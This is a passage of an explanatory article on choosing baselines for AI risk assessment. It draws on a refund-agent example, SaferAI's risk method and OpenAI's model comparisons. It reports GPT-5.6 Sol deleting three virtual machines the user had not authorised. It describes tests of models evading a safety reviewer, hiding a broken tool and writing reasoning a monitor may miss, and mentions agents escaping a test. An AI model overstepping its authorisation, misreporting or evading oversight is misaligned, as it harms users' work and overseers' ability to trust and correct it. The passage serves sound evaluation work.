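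The shop also has to decide which clerks to compare the agent with. Suppose the agent would take over only the evening shift, when tired clerks get 6% of refunds wrong. Over 10,000 such cases, their errors would cost the shop $24,000, and the agent's loss would be only 15% higher. It would be a mistake to give the agent the simple refunds, leave the disputes to the clerks, and then compare the two error rates, because the clerks would look worse for having handled the harder cases.

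### What would have happened without AI

The no-AI baseline gives the broadest measure of marginal risk because it counts everything that using AI adds or prevents. For the shop, it is the same as the human baseline only if clerks would have handled every case. If they would have, the agent adds $15,600 a month to the losses.

Suppose instead that the clerks had time for only 9,500 of the 10,000 cases, and the other 500 customers never got the $60 they were each owed. The clerks' mistakes would cost $11,400 and the unpaid refunds would cost customers $30,000, for a total of $41,400 without AI. The agent's $27,600 would then be an improvement of $13,800. The shop could easily overlook this benefit, because none of the $30,000 would appear in its accounts.

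*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which the research group SaferAI published in December 2025, applies this baseline to criminals who use AI. It divides the annual loss from an attack into four factors:

annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

SaferAI's researchers first estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts how each factor would change if the attackers had a model that could complete a particular test task, such as a hacking exercise of known difficulty. The marginal risk is the difference between the annual losses in the two cases.

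In an invented example of refund fraud, the baseline is 50 fraudsters who each make 2 attempts a year, with a 10% chance of success and $100 at stake per attempt, so the annual loss is $1,000. If AI doubles the number of fraudsters, raises their attempts to 5 each and improves their chance of success to 15%, the loss is $7,500 and the marginal risk is $6,500. The loss is now 7.5 times the baseline, although no single factor grew to more than 2.5 times its original value. The main advantage of breaking the estimate into factors is that it shows how modest changes multiply, which an expert asked for one overall figure could easily miss.

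To test whether reviewers would notice a bad baseline, SaferAI's researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them, and sent the whole set to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer in a field with a long record of attacks. An expert reviewing the baseline for a rarer kind of harm would have much less evidence to judge it by.

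The procedure can also take up to a month of part-time work per risk model, from people who know both AI and the relevant field. Its estimates probably understate total damage where a few extreme events cause most of it, because the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average. SaferAI's researchers recommend modelling such events separately.

More fundamentally, the shop can't choose a world without AI, because fraudsters would still have chatbots if it switched off its own agent. The no-AI baseline better suits a developer or government deciding whether a new model adds danger to the world. A business choosing how to handle refunds should compare its agent with the option it would otherwise use.

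Scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control have no baseline to subtract, so a multiple such as "twice the baseline" has no meaning for them. Whether an event has a baseline can depend on how the assessor describes it. The July attack on Hugging Face belongs to a category with a long human history if the assessor describes it as a break-in at a software company, but it has no human counterpart if the assessor describes it as agents leaving the test their developer had set them.

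### A limit and the reason for it

A fixed limit stays the same when the alternatives get better or worse. Every option can fail it, which can't happen when the options are only compared with each other. But somebody has to explain why the limit is set where it is.

Cost alone would not justify the shop's limit of one irreversible error a month. With running costs included, the agent remains cheaper than clerks with a chatbot until it makes nearly 11 such errors a month. The reason for the limit may be that clerks send details to the wrong customer about once a month, and the shop doesn't want customers to be worse off than before. The limit then depends on the human baseline, including any mistakes in measuring it. Alternatively, the shop might have promised its customers a certain standard. That promise would justify the limit regardless of the clerks' record.

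The limit also has to state whether it applies per month or per refund. If the shop's volume doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 refunds a month, a limit of "one a month" becomes twice as strict for each refund, while "one in 10,000" allows two a month. The monthly limit restricts total harm, while the per-refund limit gives each customer the same protection as volume grows. The shop should fix both the number and the unit before the test, because otherwise it could pick whichever limit its agent passes.

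A limit is useful only if somebody can check it. The American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours equals one in 114,155 years of continuous flying, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. By the rule of three, demonstrating directly that this limit is met would take three billion flight-hours without such a failure. The shop's limit is far easier to test, because it would take only about 30,000 refunds without a failure, which is three months' worth.

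An assessment that covers only some kinds of failure should use only part of the limit. SaferAI's researchers recommend working out how a scenario relates to the wider category of risk, then translating the general limit to that scenario. If misdirected emails make up half of the shop's irreversible errors, a test of emails alone should apply a limit of one misdirected email every two months. Otherwise the agent could reach the whole limit through emails alone and still pass.

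An agent can also meet any limit on harm by doing nothing. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a method for approving changes to agents already in service, therefore sets both a maximum level of harm and a minimum level of success. The shop could allow at most one irreversible error in 10,000 cases and require the agent to correctly pay at least 95% of the refunds that are due.

### The previous version as a baseline

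The previous version is usually the easiest baseline to measure because it has handled the same kinds of request with the same tools, and the shop already has its logs. When the proposed change is a new rule, the shop may even be able to work out from the logs what would have happened under it.

Zhao and colleagues do this by replaying recorded runs. Suppose the shop wants to stop any run in which a second model gives a tool call a risk score above 0.94. In a run with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, the new rule would intervene at the third call. The assessor sorts each recorded run into one of three groups:

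- Runs in which the new rule changes nothing keep their recorded result.
- Runs that the new rule would stop get a value that the shop sets in advance, such as the cost of passing the case to a clerk, plus any harm done before the stop.
- Runs that would continue differently, for example because the agent could try again after a refusal, need new tests, closely matching records or a worst-case estimate.

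The logs have to record when the harm occurred. If the wrong payment went out at the second call, stopping the run at the third is too late, but you can't tell this from a log that records only "wrong payment". In the researchers' experiments, leaving out the timing raised the upper limit on harm they could certify by up to 2.5 times.

Rules that let the agent try again were harder to assess. A log of 7,200 runs was not enough to approve or reject either of two such rules, because it contained no examples of what the agent does after a refusal. Zhao and colleagues restored saved copies of the environment and reran only the runs that each rule would have blocked. This method led to the same decisions as live tests and took half as many agent calls as a live test sized for those decisions. The experiments used command-line tasks in an isolated environment, so the saving for a refund agent could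 be larger or smaller.

Replay assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't know about the new rule in advance. When the researchers put the rule in the agent's instructions, the predictions no longer matched live behaviour. A new model is a bigger change than a new rule because its actions may differ from the old model's as early as the first step. The old logs show what would happen only in runs where both models act the same way.

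The serious weakness of this baseline is that it moves with every release. Suppose the version two releases back got only 1% of refunds wrong, with the same mix of errors, and lost $13,800 a month. The new agent then loses half as much as the previous version but still twice as much as the one before that. Gradual decline is even harder to notice. If the shop accepts any version that is at most 10% worse than the last, seven upgrades can nearly double the loss, even though no single decision looks careless.

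### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, although it still did so rarely. In a simulation of staff coding work, similar to the one later used for Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions, which a reasonable user would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found a similar-sized increase when it monitored real use inside the company, so the simulation probably did not cause the increase.

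In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, shut down the processes running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. OpenAI suspects this happened partly because the model is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings, which also helps it finish difficult jobs.

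In replayed ChatGPT conversations, by contrast, OpenAI found that Sol misrepresented its work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and concealed uncertainty 10% less often. An organization that compared the two models only as chatbots would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in overstepping. The previous-model baseline therefore has to come from the kind of work the organization wants the new model to do.

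In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many severity-3 flags in the Codex simulation. But Sol had been worse than its own predecessor, GPT-5.5, so this improvement doesn't establish that Astra oversteps less than GPT-5.5.

Astra's flag rate was 0.47 times GPT-5.6 Sol's, so Astra is better than GPT-5.5 only if GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was less than about 2.1 times GPT-5.5's. The 95% interval for Astra's ratio is 0.31 to 0.70, so that threshold could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.2. The threshold is lower for GPT-6 Sol, which followed later in September. OpenAI recorded 42 serious flags for GPT-6 Sol and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 50,319 tasks, a ratio of 0.64, so GPT-6 Sol is better than GPT-5.5 only if GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was less than about 1.6 times GPT-5.5's.

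Multiplying the ratios from the July and September simulations wouldn't settle the question. They used different sets of tasks and different categories of misbehaviour. A direct comparison would give GPT-5.5 and Astra the same tasks and the same grader. The Codex simulation and the office tests, which are the most relevant to overstepping, compare Astra with the GPT-5.6 models and leave GPT-5.5 out. OpenAI does give results for all three models on other measures:

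| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe biology requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Safe responses to hacking requests in chat | 92.8% | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| Safe responses to hacking requests in partly synthetic agent tests | 96.3% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Reasoning that follows an arbitrary rule on request (lower is better) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |

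Astra does better than GPT-5.5 in the first four rows, which is some evidence of general progress in handling harmful requests. But a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still delete the wrong virtual machine, so these rows are weak evidence about overstepping. The verdict also depends on which predecessor is the baseline, since Astra is slightly worse than Sol on hacking requests in chat but clearly better than GPT-5.5.

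The last row got worse with each release, so OpenAI's monitor may miss more of Astra's misbehaviour than of GPT-5.5's. The models also differ in how often they suspect a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, suggests that some of Astra's better-behaved results may be warning signs rather than good news. The scores alone can't rule out this possibility if the model suspected a test.

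### Keeping the reference still

An organization can limit drift by keeping a fixed reference alongside the previous version. For the shop, this could be the version in service when it first approved the agent, and that version's results on 2,000 recorded requests. Providers withdraw old models, so the shop should store the complete outputs as well as the scores. If it later changes its grader, it can regrade the old outputs.

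Stored outputs help less when the test changes. In September, OpenAI slightly updated several of its tests and ran the models again. One test measures how often a model tries to get around a safety reviewer that has just blocked its action. The rate for the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 5% to 7.3%. Another test gives the model a task that needs web search, but with a broken search tool, and measures how often the model fails to admit that the tool is broken. OpenAI first put Sol's failure rate at 10 times Astra's. In figures published later that month, Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%, a ratio of nearly 50.

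Astra came out ahead both times, so the ranking looks reliable. The ratio between the two scores is not reliable, and comparing Sol's old score with Astra's new one would give a third ratio. Each time the shop changes its test, it should run at least one old version on both the old and the new test.

Safeguards can shift a comparison just as much. In the office-software tests, OpenAI found that adding instructions on when to ask the user for approval (a confirmation policy) cut the overall rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The table shows how many times higher Sol's rate was in each combination.

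| | Astra without the policy | Astra with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sol without the policy | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Sol with the policy | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The 5.5 is the figure for the models without the policy. The 2.7 is more relevant to customers, who get the policy by default. The other two figures compare a protected model with an unprotected one. An evaluator can make that comparison by accident if the old version ran with precautions that its replacement lacks. This could happen with GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had used extra cautious instructions to stop earlier models from overwriting users' files, and trained GPT-5.6 to avoid the problem without them.

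### What to report

An assessment should state what the agent's failures were compared with and whether a different comparison would have changed the verdict. To check this, the assessor should add the baseline most likely to overturn the verdict. An assessor who recommends an upgrade because it beats the previous version should also test it against a fixed limit, and one who rejects an agent because it loses more than a supervised chatbot should also compare total costs. The last column of the checklist gives the answers for the refund agent.

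| Item | What to state | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and reason | The alternative, and the decision that depends on it | Clerks with a chatbot, because the shop is deciding whether to remove the clerk |
| Unit | What counts as one case and as one failure | Errors that take effect, per 10,000 refund cases |
| Task mix | Where the cases came from, and which ones the baseline can't cover | One month's refunds, with the same mix of simple and disputed cases on both sides |
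| Safeguards on both sides | Who or what checks each system, and its permissions | A clerk reads every chatbot draft; nobody checks the agent |
| Absolute and relative rates | Both rates, their difference and their ratio | 1% with the chatbot and 2% with the agent: 100 more errors a month, or twice as many |
| Interval | The range that chance allows, especially for rare failures | 10 irreversible errors observed; an average of 5 to 18 is plausible |
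| Severity | The loss from each kind of failure, and who bears it | $7,600 from reversible errors and $20,000 from irreversible ones, partly borne by customers |
| Verdict under a second baseline | Whether the conclusion survives | Rejected as an unchecked agent on losses, and again under the limit of one irreversible error a month; cheapest on total cost, but by less than the margin of error |
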